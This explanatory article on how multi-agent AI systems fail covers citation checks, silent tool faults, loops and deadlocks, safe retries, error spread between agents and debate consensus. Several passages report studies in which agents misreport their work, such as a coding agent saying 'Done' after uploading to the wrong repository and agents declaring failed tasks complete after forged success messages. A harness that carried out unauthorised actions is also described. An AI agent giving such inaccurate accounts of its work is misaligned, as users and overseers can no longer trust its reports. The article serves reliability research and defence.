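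A person can confirm in seconds that a cited page exists, but has to read it to know whether it supports the claim. Gemini's research agent cited an average of 113 URLs per question, so a person may have time to check only a sample of them. Opening citations also doesn't help to check claims that have no citation.

Hirsch and colleagues reduced these problems with two small changes to AI-Q, which they tested separately. They gave the orchestrator excerpts from the original pages instead of the researcher agents' notes, and in the other test they told it not to use uncited information. On a set of 50 questions, each change raised citation recall by about five points from a baseline of 64.5%, without a noticeable loss of quality.

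### Inspecting the outside state

Checking the final state can also expose a false report of work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that merged some code, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". But it had uploaded the code to the wrong repository, so the change the user had asked for was still unfinished. The tests couldn't reveal the mistake, but opening the user's change request would have.

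A success message from a tool doesn't prove that the action succeeded. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a request to return a purchase, received a forged success message, and ended the run without checking the order's status. Four of the six text-based agents in the study declared almost every altered task complete, but 54% to 85% of those runs had failed. The study tested single agents, and it added obstacles deliberately, so failure rates in ordinary use are probably lower.

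This check requires access to the outside system and a separate query for each change. Some systems take time to update, so querying them too early can give the wrong answer. Even when the final state is correct, the agent's account of how it reached that state may be false, as in the audio delivery example.

### Letting agents abstain

Developers can also give agents an acceptable way to report that they found nothing. The anomaly detector's empty result could then reach the user as "the analysis returned no result". But more questions will go unanswered, and the orchestrator needs instructions for what to do next, such as trying another source or asking the user.

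An agent must detect that it lacks evidence before it can abstain. In HaluCheck, where models could answer "uncertain", GPT-5.4 did so for 92% of the English descriptions of made-up people and things. It did so for fewer than 1% of the agent runs, though it misjudged more than a quarter of them. The option to abstain therefore works best together with a check by the harness, which can detect an empty tool result without relying on the model's confidence.

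### A second model as checker

A common remedy is to have another model review the answer. Suppose an agent is wrong 20% of the time and the checker misses one error in ten. If their mistakes are independent, only 2% of all answers are undetected errors. But suppose half of the agent's errors come from a false belief or bad document that the checker shares, and the checker misses all of those. The rate of undetected errors rises to

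$$0.10 + 0.10 \times 0.10 = 0.11,$$

or 11%, more than five times as high.

A different model may not share the false belief, but the same evidence can still mislead it. If the checker receives only the sentence about the hotel, it cannot detect that the routing result is missing. Pitre and colleagues found that debating teams made up of one model had more trouble recovering from mistakes than mixed teams, and they suggest that shared blind spots may be the cause.

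In the industrial maintenance study, a judge model flagged 92.2% of the runs in which people had found hallucinations, but it also raised many false alarms. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.855, while flagging every run would have scored 0.812. The judge identified only 3 of the 17 cases in which an agent referred to something that did not exist or had never happened. Its prompt had fields for the agents' reasoning and final response but no separate field for tool results, which may explain some of the misses.

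Luan and colleagues tested a weaker form of review, in which the same model received its failed answer and an instruction to check its assumptions and evidence, but not the trace. Within three attempts, this repaired 3.73% of the failed runs, while rerunning the task repaired 6.90%. The difference was not statistically significant in any of the three systems, but there was no sign that the review helped.

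A checker is more useful when it has evidence that the first agent lacked or ignored. In Qiu and colleagues' tests on written passages, web search results helped five Qwen3 models detect factual errors, generally more than extra reasoning did. For an agent's claim about its own work, the equivalent evidence is the record of its tool calls and their results.

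## Checking tool calls: stalls, loops and empty results

A recorded tool call shows that an agent sent a request to outside software, but not whether the software produced the intended result or the agent interpreted the reply correctly. To find out, an investigator has to follow the call from start to finish.

### The stages of a tool call

Suppose Veldra's analyst has to look up the exchange rate itself. It chooses a tool and fills in the arguments, in this case two currencies and a date. The harness or the service checks whether the agent has permission to use the tool. The service then executes the request and returns a result, which the model reads in its context. At most of these stages, a fault can be loud (it produces an error signal) or quiet (it doesn't).

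| Stage | Loud fault | Quiet fault |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of tool | Calls a tool that doesn't exist | Gives a rate from memory without calling a tool |
| Arguments | Writes the date in a format the service rejects | Asks for the wrong date |
| Permission | The service refuses access | The account can see only part of the data |
| Execution | Exception, timeout or rate limit (a cap on requests per minute or day) | The harness never runs the call |
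| Returned result | A garbled reply that the harness can't process | Empty, partial or outdated data |
| Reading | None | Treats an error or an empty result as an answer |

A good answer can hide an agent's failure to use the right tool. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent running on GPT-OSS-120B that had a unit converter but did every conversion from memory. A judge model gave the run 9.3 out of 10 for task completion and 1.2 for tool use.

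Many faults in tool-call arguments are formatting errors. *AgentFixer* (Mulian, Galanti and colleagues, 2026) reports that output the next program could not parse caused nearly 38% of task failures in IBM's multi-agent system CUGA. Typical examples were missing fields and malformed JSON (a text format for structured data). The figure covers messages between agents as well as tool calls, so it doesn't show how many failures began with a tool's arguments.

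At the permission stage, a harness can either allow or block a call whose authorisation is invalid or out of date. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026) tested both defaults with 100 unauthorised actions. The harness that allowed calls by default carried out all 100, and the one that blocked them by default carried out none.

The harness can also silently skip tool calls. In ToolMaze, a benchmark for recovery from tool failures, models sometimes wrote several tool calls in one reply. The harness ran only the first call but kept the whole reply in the context, so at the next step the model treated the others as if they had run. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) fixed this by cutting off each stored reply after its first call.

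### Success codes without usable data

Web services attach a status code to every reply. Code 200 means that the request succeeded, and 429 means that the client has sent too many requests. A 200 shows only that the service handled the request, and the data may still be useless. Simple checks by the harness catch many such cases:

| Quiet fault | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| No usable data | A search finds no reports for a company that publishes one every year | Require at least one result, or a second search |
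| Partial output | The service returns the first 50 of 120 records | Compare the number of records with the stated total |
| Changed schema (the names and types of the fields) | The service renames "rate" to "value", and the harness reads the missing rate as zero | Require the expected fields |
| Old cached value | The service returns last month's exchange rate | Check the date of the data |

These checks depend on someone knowing what a normal result looks like, which is harder when the tool never had access to all the data. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) examined 15 tools from ToolUniverse, a collection of scientific tools for agents. Many failures arose because the tool's interface exposed only some of the fields, filters or pages of the underlying database. An agent that finds no matching study with such a tool can't conclude that none exists.

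Iannillo and colleagues classified 13,824 publicly reported failures of tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Explicit errors made up 71.2%, wrong or malformed content 19.1%, and delays or missing replies 9.7%. As with other bug reports, the true share of faults that produce no explicit error is probably higher.

A run can fail silently even when its tool calls return errors. In one of the SymFail runs collected by Luan and colleagues, the agents had to calculate the refund for orders cancelled in February 2023. The shop's web address was a placeholder that the system had never filled in. The first request failed with an error, the agent added "https://" to the placeholder, and the second request failed too. The system then answered 58.99 without having retrieved any orders, when the correct amount was 406.53. Searching the trace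 for errors would have revealed the fault at once, but checking the final output for errors would have missed it.

### The Stephen King run

Another SymFail run contained no errors at all. A system built with AG2, an open-source framework for multi-agent systems, had to find how long it takes to travel from Stephen King's hometown to the nearest national park. It ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. To answer, it needed the coordinates of the town and the park, a route between them and the park's identifier on a map. The appendix to the study prints the trace:

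| Step | Request | Status | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open the Wikipedia page on Stephen King | 200 | A page with a recorded length of 889,638 |
| 2 | Ask Wikipedia's data service for coordinates | 200 | The page's number and its title, "Stephen King", but no coordinates |
| 3 | Open the Wikipedia page on Stephen King | 200 | A page with a recorded length of 889,638 |
| End | Final output: open the same page again | None | No travel time |

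The expected duration was 1 hour 33 minutes. The run never reached the routing service, which could have supplied it.

The second reply was probably accurate, because it was the entry for King and an article about a person normally has no coordinates. The agent should have asked about the town, so the first mistake seems to be in the arguments of the second call. Luan and colleagues marked the third result as the point of failure because the agent repeated a request there without making progress. They chose these points as places to intervene and don't claim that each one is the root cause.

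A check for a coordinates field would have exposed the problem at step 2. The harness could then have reported the missing coordinates to the agent, which might have looked up the town. When Luan and colleagues later replayed this task, the same data service returned a 429 rate-limit error, so an investigator who had only the replay would have blamed the rate limit.

### How well agents recover

*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, June 2026) introduced ToolMaze, a set of 400 single-agent tasks for measuring recovery from tool faults under controlled conditions. The tasks use 270 simulated tools for work such as booking flights and sending email. Each task runs once without a fault and once with each of four faults. The fault is either explicit, such as an error code, or a plausible-looking reply with wrong content, and it affects either the first call only or every call to that tool.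 An agent can overcome a first-call fault by repeating the call, but a lasting fault requires another tool. A quarter of the tasks have no alternative tool, so the right response to a lasting fault in those tasks is to stop and report the problem.

Zhu and colleagues tested nine models with two prompts. The second prompt included a warning that tools might fail, along with instructions to check whether results made sense and to stop if no alternative remained. The table shows the percentage of tasks that three of the models completed, first without the warning and then with it.

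| Model | No fault | Explicit, brief | Explicit, lasting | Quiet, brief | Quiet, lasting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0 | 49.0 → 75.5 | 27.0 → 39.5 | 5.8 → 27.8 | 6.0 → 25.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.3 | 59.8 → 65.3 | 30.0 → 42.5 | 6.8 → 43.3 | 9.0 → 34.0 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 56.5 | 36.5 → 44.3 | 22.8 → 25.3 | 9.5 → 9.3 | 7.3 → 9.0 |

The agent could recover from a brief quiet fault just by making the same call again, but without a warning, Claude completed fewer than 6% of tasks with these faults. With the warning, the nine models recovered from an average of 81% of brief explicit faults but only 28% of brief quiet ones.

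The warning may have helped partly because the ordinary prompt told agents to complete every part of the task and never mentioned stopping, although stopping was sometimes the correct response. The harness fault described above may also have caused some failures. But neither the prompt nor the harness fault explains why quiet faults did so much more damage than explicit ones, since agents faced both kinds under the same prompts and in the same harness.

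Larger models were not much better at recovery. Among the six open models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of 17.9 points in ordinary success but only 4.9 points in recovery. Iannillo and colleagues also found no clear benefit from size between GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B. They ran 25 tasks in three agent frameworks and introduced faults in the proportions found in the MCP bug reports. With faults, the average task-completion score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. The larger model failed to finish 20 of its 225 runs with faults, and 18 of those hit the 50-minute time limit. The study compared only two models from one family, so it can't rule out a modest effect of size.

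*ReliabilityBench* reports better results, but its faults were easier to handle. Gupta made about 15% to 20% of tool calls fail, with timeouts, rate limits, partial replies, changed schemas and stale data. A simple agent recovered from 38 of 47 explicit errors, or 81%, the same rate as for brief explicit faults in ToolMaze. An agent designed to reflect on its failures recovered from 35 of 52. Rate limits did the most harm, because agents sometimes gave up instead of waiting, but the gap was only four runs, with 75 of 80 succeeding under rate limits and 79 of 80 under timeouts. The models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, are also old.

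*Bench2Robust* (2026) added tool failures to existing benchmarks for customer service and function calling. Performance fell in 69 of 70 combinations of model and task group, by up to 46.7 points.

A more specific warning can help with quiet faults. In *Outcome Monitors* (2026), a program checks each tool result and, if it breaks an expected rule, attaches a note naming the rule and the tools available for recovery. The test used 80 of ToolMaze's harder tasks and four models, two each from the DeepSeek V4 and Qwen 3.7 families. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) reports that the notes raised success from 10.9% to 28.1%. Most tasks still failed, so detecting bad results is not enough on its own.

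### How runs stall

A run can also fail because it stops making progress. In the original MAST data, repeated steps and failure to recognise when to stop made up a combined 28% of all failures found.

The simplest stall is a repeated failed call. After an error, the agent's context contains the same task and tools as before, plus the error message. If the message doesn't indicate what to change, the model may well generate the same call again. In the runs that Iannillo and colleagues flagged for this behavior, agents retried the failing tool an average of about four times in a row.

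In a deadlock, two or more agents wait for each other and none can continue. For example, a writer may wait for an analyst's figures while the analyst waits for the writer's outline. An orchestrator that waits for all its subagents to finish can also cause a deadlock if one of them asks it a question and waits for the reply.

*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested this with a classic computer science problem. Five agents sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and an agent needs both adjacent forks to eat. If all five pick up their left fork at once, nobody can eat. When the agents acted simultaneously and without exchanging messages, GPT-5.2 groups deadlocked in 25% of episodes, Claude Opus 4.5 groups in 55% and Gemini 2.5 Flash groups in 90%. Agents that acted at random deadlocked in only 13%, because they rarely all made the same choice. The benchmark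 counts an episode as deadlocked as soon as every fork is taken and no agent has two, even though an agent could still put its fork down, so the rates may overstate how often a group would have stayed stuck. Each rate is based on 20 or 30 episodes.

The same study tested rule changes with Gemini 2.5 Flash. One round of messages before each action barely helped, and 87% of episodes still ended in deadlock. With three rounds, none of the 20 episodes did. Deadlock also fell to zero when even-numbered agents had to take the right fork first and odd-numbered agents the left. A developer can apply the same idea to shared files by requiring agents to lock them in an order that prevents a circle of agents waiting for one another.

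Taking turns removed deadlock for most models, but Claude Opus 4.5 still failed in 60% of these episodes. Its agents chose to wait so often that they ran out of time.

If the harness records which agent is waiting for which, it can find a deadlock automatically. *SyncPlan* (2026) draws an arrow from each waiting agent to the one it is waiting for. If the arrows form a closed loop, no agent in the loop can continue, so the coordinator makes a new plan. This doesn't work if an agent only writes in a message that it will wait, because the harness doesn't record that wait.

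In a livelock, the agents stay active but get no closer to the goal. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) uses this distinction for robots. A review loop in which the checker never accepts the work, as in some MAESTRO runs, also fits the description. The checker may raise a new objection each time, or apply a requirement that the writer never received. A limit on the number of rounds ends the loop, but the harness should then report the work as unapproved. Giving the writer and the checker the same written criteria also helps. If the checker makes the same objection twice, the orchestrator or a person can decide who is right.

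An agent may also keep working after it finishes the task because it has no clear stopping condition. "Find the 2025 revenue and one source for it" provides one, unlike "research the company thoroughly." When a program can test the condition, the harness can end the run without relying on the agent's judgment.

### A simple loop detector

A harness can detect many stalls by comparing recent steps:

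1. After each tool call, save the tool, the arguments, the result and the state of the task. Remove details that change every time, such as timestamps and request numbers.
2. Compare this record with those of the previous ten steps.
3. At the first match, warn the agent that it has repeated a call and that nothing has changed.
4. At the second match, stop the agent and report the repeated call to the orchestrator or the user.

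The state of the task is a list of what the agents have achieved, such as facts found, files changed and items completed. It can't include the conversation history, because that grows at every step and no two records of the state would match.

In the Stephen King run, the third call would match the first if the page content and the list of facts found were unchanged. The agent would then receive a warning, and trying to open the page again would end the run. A detector comparing only neighbouring steps would miss the repetition because the coordinates query came between the two page requests.

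The detector also stops legitimate polling, in which an agent repeatedly checks whether a slow job has finished. For example, if an agent checks a 20-minute software build every minute, the tool, arguments, reply ("running") and task state are the same each time, so the detector would stop the agent at the third check. A developer can prevent this by exempting replies that mark a job as pending and giving the job a time limit instead. It is better for the harness to wait and call the model only when the job ends, which also saves tokens.

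The detector also misses loops in which something trivial changes, such as a search query that the agent rewords every time. A second rule can catch these by warning when the task's state has not changed for, say, 15 steps. But an agent that reads 20 files before drawing a conclusion would also trigger this rule, so it should not stop a run on its own.

People also find it hard to tell a stall from useful repetition. SymFail's annotators agreed much less on whether a run contained repeated or stalled progress (a kappa of 0.37) than on the other three categories (0.69 to 0.72). Their written rule, which is also helpful for investigators, counts repetition as a fault only after the trace has shown that the current plan can't succeed. One justified retry doesn't count, and neither does a retry with new arguments or evidence.

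### Nested retries, budgets and deadlines

Retries can multiply when several layers of a system each make their own. Suppose an orchestrator assigns a task up to three times. Each time, the subagent calls the tool up to three times, and for each call the software that contacts the service sends the request up to three times. If the service is down, it receives

$$3 \times 3 \times 3 = 27$$

requests. With a timeout of 30 seconds each, the run spends 13.5 minutes waiting. The agents' traces show only nine calls, because the last layer makes its retries inside the tool. If each layer instead makes three retries after its first attempt, the total is $4^3 = 64$.

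The outer retry layers add little when faults are brief. If each request has an independent 10% chance of failing, all three requests in the innermost layer fail only once in 1,000 calls. The system makes all 27 requests mainly when the fault lasts, and then none of them helps. In the MCP bug reports, 91% of the failures with a known duration were permanent, although brief failures are less likely to be reported.

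One solution is to let only one layer retry. Another is to give all layers a shared retry budget, which limits the total number of retries. With a budget of five for the whole run, the failed request above would reach the service at most six times. A layer's response should also depend on the type of error. After a rate-limit error, it should wait longer before each new attempt, but if permission is refused or a tool is missing, it should try a different approach straight away.

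An orchestrator should give its subagents a deadline as a fixed time of day. If every agent has its own two-minute timeout instead, a subagent that starts late may still be working after the user's request has expired. Suppose the user needs an answer by 12:02:00 and the orchestrator needs 20 seconds to write it. The orchestrator tells the subagent to return by 12:01:40, and the subagent passes the same limit to its tools. At 12:01:30, the subagent should not start a search that usually takes 15 seconds. It should return what it has and state what is missing.

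### Calls that are safe to repeat

Before retrying a call, the system needs to check whether running it again would do harm. Reading a web page twice or setting a ticket's status to "closed" twice is usually harmless, but paying an invoice twice is not. An operation is idempotent if doing it several times has the same effect as doing it once.

Timeouts are difficult to handle when the tool call changes something, such as making a payment. The payment may have gone through even though the confirmation never arrived. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) describes three ways to guess wrong. If the system repeats the payment, it may pay twice. If it assumes success, the invoice may remain unpaid. If it asks for a refund, it may receive money it never paid.

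A common protection is an idempotency key, a unique label that stays the same when the system repeats a request. The service records the label and doesn't carry out the same action twice. This works only if the service supports such keys and the agent reuses the same key when it retries.

Xu tested this protection with recorded requests from two small models, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash. The requests added alerts, updated tickets or changed the status of a case in a test database. In 200 trials with a crash or a repeated request, each of three simpler harnesses duplicated the action 117 times, while the full harness never did. The full harness used idempotency keys, logged the start and finish of every action, and checked the database after a crash.

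Without that last check there were still no duplicates, but in all 100 trials where the crash came just after the action, the harness could not determine whether the action had happened. Keys therefore make retries safe, but the system also needs a way to look up what the service did. With all these protections, the harness handled only about one seventh as many actions per second as the simplest version.

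Agents often can't tell from a tool's description whether it protects against duplicates. Trofimov and Novikov examined the descriptions of 98,291 tools in the official MCP registry. Many used the standard fields for describing a tool's effects, but those fields give only rough hints and can't fully express any of the safeguards that Trofimov and Novikov consider necessary. Developers therefore have to check the documentation of each tool that spends money, sends messages or changes records, and switch off automatic retries for those not documented as protecting against duplicates.

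## How errors pass between agents

A search that returns the wrong year harms the user only if the error reaches the final answer. In a multi-agent system, the error gets there through handoffs between agents. At each handoff, an agent can pass the error on, correct it or add a new one.

### The arithmetic of a chain

Suppose a run has ten handoffs, each correct with probability 0.98, and the errors are independent. The probability that all ten are correct is

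$$0.98^{10} \approx 0.82.$$

A system with ten handoffs that each work 98% of the time fails in almost one run in five. With 50 handoffs, it fails in nearly two runs out of three. If a checker catches and corrects half of the errors at each step, the error rate per handoff falls from 2% to 1%, and the probability that a run with ten handoffs is correct rises to $0.99^{10} \approx 0.90$.

The calculation assumes that one wrong part spoils the whole. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) explains that this often holds because agents that work on different subtasks provide no redundancy. If three agents answer the same question, two can outvote one that is wrong, but if one agent finds the revenue and another finds the exchange rate, both have to be right.

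The calculation also assumes that errors are independent, which they often aren't. Suppose a bad document misleads all ten agents in 2% of runs, and no agent makes a mistake in the other runs. Each handoff is still correct 98% of the time, but 98% of runs now succeed. The error rate per handoff therefore isn't enough to predict how often the system fails.

Later agents sometimes repair a mistake, which the simple model ignores. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, gives a formula for debates that also works for a chain. Let $p_t$ be the probability that the work is correct after $t$ handoffs. At each handoff, correct work becomes wrong with probability $a$, and wrong work becomes correct with probability $b$:

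$$p_{t+1} = (1-a)\,p_t + b\,(1-p_t).$$

Over many handoffs, $p_t$ approaches $b/(a+b)$. With $a = 0.02$ and $b = 0.10$, work that starts out correct has a 0.88 probability of still being correct after ten handoffs, and that probability never falls below 0.83, however long the chain. The formula also shows that if a team's answers are already right more often than $b/(a+b)$, every further round of discussion lowers the team's accuracy.

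A checker can add errors of its own. Suppose the checker in the first example still corrects half of the errors but also spoils 1% of the correct results. Each handoff is then correct with probability

$$0.98 \times 0.99 + 0.02 \times 0.5 = 0.9802,$$

and the whole run with probability 0.82, the same as without a checker. When errors are rare, even a few false alarms can cancel the benefit. New faults during repair are common in practice. In the security study by Bai and colleagues, 30.6% of the confirmed silent failures were vulnerabilities that the agents had introduced themselves.

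### Details lost in summaries

A summary leaves things out, so the agent writing it has to predict which details the next agent will need. Veldra's searcher left out the year, and the planner could not recover it from the message.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, state the limit precisely. Let $Y$ be the correct answer, $C$ the full context and $M$ a message written from that context. Then

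$$I(Y;M) \le I(Y;C),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. The proof is short. An agent that has the full context could write the message itself and then do whatever the recipient would have done with it. The best possible decision based on the context is therefore at least as good as the best one based on the message.

Tran and Kiela point out that a good summary can still help, because real models use a long, cluttered context less well. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) found evidence of this in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. The rate at which agents failed to use information established earlier was 15.8% to 25.2% for single agents but 8.3% for teams with an orchestrator, which combined the workers' findings.

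The loss is most serious when each agent has only part of the evidence. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this with five copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, which had to choose among four candidates. All five saw four criteria that favoured the wrong candidate, and each also saw two of six other criteria that favoured the right one. The agents shared all of their private criteria in only 6% of the tasks. After debating, they chose correctly 18.2% of the time, worse than the 25% expected from guessing. A single copy with all the evidence chose correctly 92.5% of the time. The Claude Mythos 5 groups in Anthropic's similar experiment reached about 85%, so the size of the loss depends heavily on the model.

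Developers can reduce the loss by giving handoffs a fixed format, though this protects only the details that the format's designer thought of. If Veldra's searcher had had to fill in the amount, the currency, the financial year and the source document, it would probably have written "2024", and the harness could have compared that with the request.

### Assumptions and conflicting versions

An agent that lacks a detail can request it or make an assumption. Often only the second is possible, because a subagent started through a tool call returns one result and then ends. Suppose the planner tells the analyst to convert 480 million dollars to euros without specifying a rate. The analyst could use the year's average exchange rate or the year-end rate. It picks one and returns only the converted figure, so the planner receives no indication that the analyst chose a rate.

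When a subagent's task leaves out a detail, the subagent may fill the gap with an assumption, which the next agent treats as an established fact. A simple precaution is to require each agent to list its assumptions with its result. It also helps to let a subagent return a question instead of an answer, so that the orchestrator can restart it with the missing detail.

Agents can also work from different versions of the same information. For example, one agent may move a flight to the next day while another, still reading the old itinerary, confirms the hotel for the original night. Each agent's work is consistent with the version it has. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites a case from the SagaLLM study in which parallel bookings conflicted after a flight was cancelled. The system did not check the overall state and could not undo the earlier steps.

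Databases have a standard protection against this. Every record has a version number, and to update a record, an agent must give the number it read. If another agent has changed the record since then, the database rejects the update and the agent has to read the record again. This prevents agents from overwriting each other's changes, but an agent can still act on an old copy of a record that it doesn't try to update.

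More channels between agents create more opportunities for coordination failures. Kim and colleagues counted misread messages, clashes over who does what and differences in state as coordination failures. The failure rate was 1.8% in teams with an orchestrator, 3.2% in debates and 12.4% in teams with both an orchestrator and direct messages between workers.

### How far a single error spreads

In March 2026, Xie and colleagues tracked one false statement through six common agent frameworks. Much of their study concerns deliberate attacks, but they also imitated an accident by putting an outdated notice about a change of data source into the standing instructions of the agent that started the work. They then recorded which agents relied on it.

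In five of the six frameworks, every agent eventually did, even in systems with a reviewer. In chains, the error advanced one agent at a time. In systems with an orchestrator, it reached all the workers at once as soon as the orchestrator accepted it. The starting point therefore mattered a great deal:

| Framework | Error starts with the orchestrator | Error starts with a worker |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 100% of agents affected | 9.7% |
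| CrewAI | 100% | 15.9% |

Xie and colleagues describe the spread with a model borrowed from the study of epidemics. Let $s_i(t)$ be the probability that agent $i$ relies on the error in round $t$. Then

$$s_i(t+1) = (1-\delta)\,s_i(t) + \bigl(1-s_i(t)\bigr)\Bigl[1-\prod_{j}\bigl(1-\beta s_j(t)\bigr)\Bigr],$$

where the product covers all the agents whose messages agent $i$ reads. The number $\beta$ is the probability that one affected agent convinces a reader in a given round, and $\delta$ is the probability that an affected agent drops the error. If every agent reads $k$ others, a rare error spreads when $k\beta > \delta$. In groups where all the agents read each other's messages, the best fit was $\beta = 0.37$ and $\delta = 0.025$, so the error would spread even if each agent read only one other.

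These numbers are for a false notice placed in an agent's instructions, which models learn to follow. When Xie and colleagues instead inserted a false claim as an ordinary message, it seldom reached the final result. The main exception was MetaGPT on logic and calculation problems, where the rate was 46.7%. An outdated line in a project's instructions is therefore probably more dangerous than a wrong remark by one worker.

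The study also measured how many rounds of work the error had affected by the time a correction was made. The average was 1.0 rounds for a correction at step 2 and 3.9 for one at step 6. This shows only that a later correction leaves more work to redo, although Xie and colleagues interpret it as growing resistance to correction.

### Agreement because others agree

When agents debate, each one reads the others' answers and may adopt them without checking the evidence. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's test with divided evidence, agents that had chosen the wrong candidate along with all four of their peers abandoned that choice only 4.4% of the time after reading the peers' messages, compared with 63% when the messages came from an unrelated task. With unrelated messages, the group's accuracy was about the same as guessing, but the comparison shows that the agents could change their answers and that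 agreement kept them from doing so.

Agreement after a discussion is weaker evidence than agreement between independent answers. On 250 difficult exam questions, five copies of Llama 3.1 8B all gave the same wrong answer in 16.4% of cases after a debate, compared with 2.4% when they answered separately.

The largest study of such debates is by Pitre and colleagues at Virginia Tech, from October 2026. Teams of three, five or seven open models, from Llama 3.2 3B to GPT-OSS-120B, worked on 7,300 tasks from eight datasets covering finance, medicine, ethics, general knowledge, programming and questions that combine several facts. In most debates, the agents first answered independently and stated their confidence. They then read each other's answers and reasons and could revise their own, for up to five rounds. If they still disagreed, a moderator chose the answer.

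The teams failed 3,543 tasks, 3,211 of them after more than one round. GPT-5.4 nano labelled the errors in those debates, and one debate could receive several labels. Three people labelled each debate in a sample of 200, and the automatic labels matched the labels they agreed on well (an F1 score of 0.84 for the detailed categories).

For contrast, Pitre and colleagues labelled 500 successful debates from the six datasets that don't involve programming. They compared these with the 2,277 failed debates from the same datasets, weighted to give the same mix of tasks:

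| Error | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Use of tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Coordination | 14% | 53% |
| Any consensus error | 51% | 93% |
| Premature consensus | 20% | 71% |
| Any recovery error | 37% | 94% |
| Persistent wrong framing | 8% | 60% |

Premature consensus means agents agree before anyone has checked the answer. Persistent wrong framing means they keep a mistaken reading of the question after someone has offered a better one. Reasoning and evidence errors were equally common in successful and failed debates, and 91.2% of the successful debates contained at least one error. Pitre and colleagues conclude that success depends on whether a team recovers from its mistakes.

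The kinds of error also changed from round to round. Reasoning and framing errors were most common in round 1. The number of errors peaked in round 2, when the agents first saw each other's answers and consensus errors became more common. Later rounds had fewer new errors, but a larger share of them were failures to recover. Part of this pattern follows from how the errors are defined, because agents can't agree prematurely until they have read each other's answers.

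### What the contrast group can show

The 94% figure is partly true by definition, because a debate that ends with a wrong answer has necessarily failed to recover from something. But recovery errors also appeared in 37% of the successful debates in the contrast group, so the label doesn't just mean that the answer was wrong.

But GPT-5.4 nano labelled failed and successful debates with different prompts. For failed debates, it was asked what had gone wrong. For successful ones, it was not told the outcome and could answer that there were no errors. This difference alone could produce a gap between the two groups. Communication errors appeared in 34.6% of the successes and 18.4% of the failures, a difference that Pitre and colleagues attribute mainly to the prompts.

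A smaller test in the same study avoids this problem. In each of its 152 pairs of debates, both debates addressed the same question, but only one reached the right answer. Another model labelled all 304 debates without being shown the outcomes. It found premature consensus in 134, split almost evenly between debates with right and wrong answers. Failure to settle a disagreement was also about equally common in both groups. The large gap in the main comparison therefore probably comes from the prompts and from failed debates having harder questions, although the smaller test also used stricter definitions. The smaller test didn't include persistent wrong framing, so that contrast remains untested.

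This makes sense because agreeing without checking does no harm when the answer is right. Premature consensus in a failed trace marks a point where the team missed a chance to catch the mistake, which usually happened earlier. For the same reason, a warning from the study's early-warning model doesn't necessarily mean the answer will be wrong. The model predicts only premature consensus, which it did one round ahead with 66% accuracy, compared with 56% for never giving a warning.

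The agents' recorded answers are firmer evidence because they don't depend on labels. The first majority was wrong in about 61% of the debates, and discussion corrected about a third of those. The first majority was right in the other 39%, and discussion spoiled about a tenth of those. Overall, discussion corrected almost six times as many answers as it spoiled, but on the ethics questions it spoiled almost four times as many as it corrected.

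Larger teams made little difference to the overall failure rate, but they were worse at using a correct minority answer:

| Share of debates | 3 agents | 7 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong first majority, right final answer | 19.5% | 22.1% |
| Right first majority, wrong final answer | 3.4% | 4.0% |
| Correct minority prevails over a wrong majority | 7.9% | 2.5% |
| Team overrides a correct minority | 11.4% | 17.7% |

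The seven-agent teams usually included models that the smaller teams lacked, such as GPT-OSS-120B, so team size wasn't the only difference. Stated confidence didn't help identify the agent that was right. It rose by 10.5 points during debates that ended with a wrong answer and by 5.5 points in the others. It is more useful to save each agent's first answer, before it reads the others, and to check the evidence behind any that disagree.

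### Do several agents beat one?

Kim and colleagues compared single agents with four kinds of team on six benchmarks. They used nine models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and gave teams and single agents similar computing budgets. The table shows average success rates for single agents and for teams with an orchestrator.

| Task | Single agent | Orchestrator and workers |
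|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 31.9% |
| Office work | 62.9% | 62.1% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | 50.6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 27.8% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% |

The financial questions were easy to divide, so one worker could read company filings while others looked at the news and at operations. In Minecraft, where players craft objects from materials, each step depends on the one before. A single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and crafted the object. The team assigned one worker to the recipe and another to an inventory every worker could already see, and used up its budget on messages. Workers that never communicated did worst, at 17.0%.

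Averaged over all tasks and kinds of team, performance was almost the same as a single agent's (a relative change of -0.3%). Teams tended to do worse when the single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time, which left less to gain from coordination.

The study is often cited for its "error amplification" figures of 17.2 for independent agents, 7.8 for debates and 4.4 for teams with an orchestrator. These are estimates of how much extra work coordination failures caused, based on the tokens in the traces, not of how many more wrong answers the agents gave. Independent agents failed 63.0% of the tasks and single agents 53.4%, a ratio of about 1.2.

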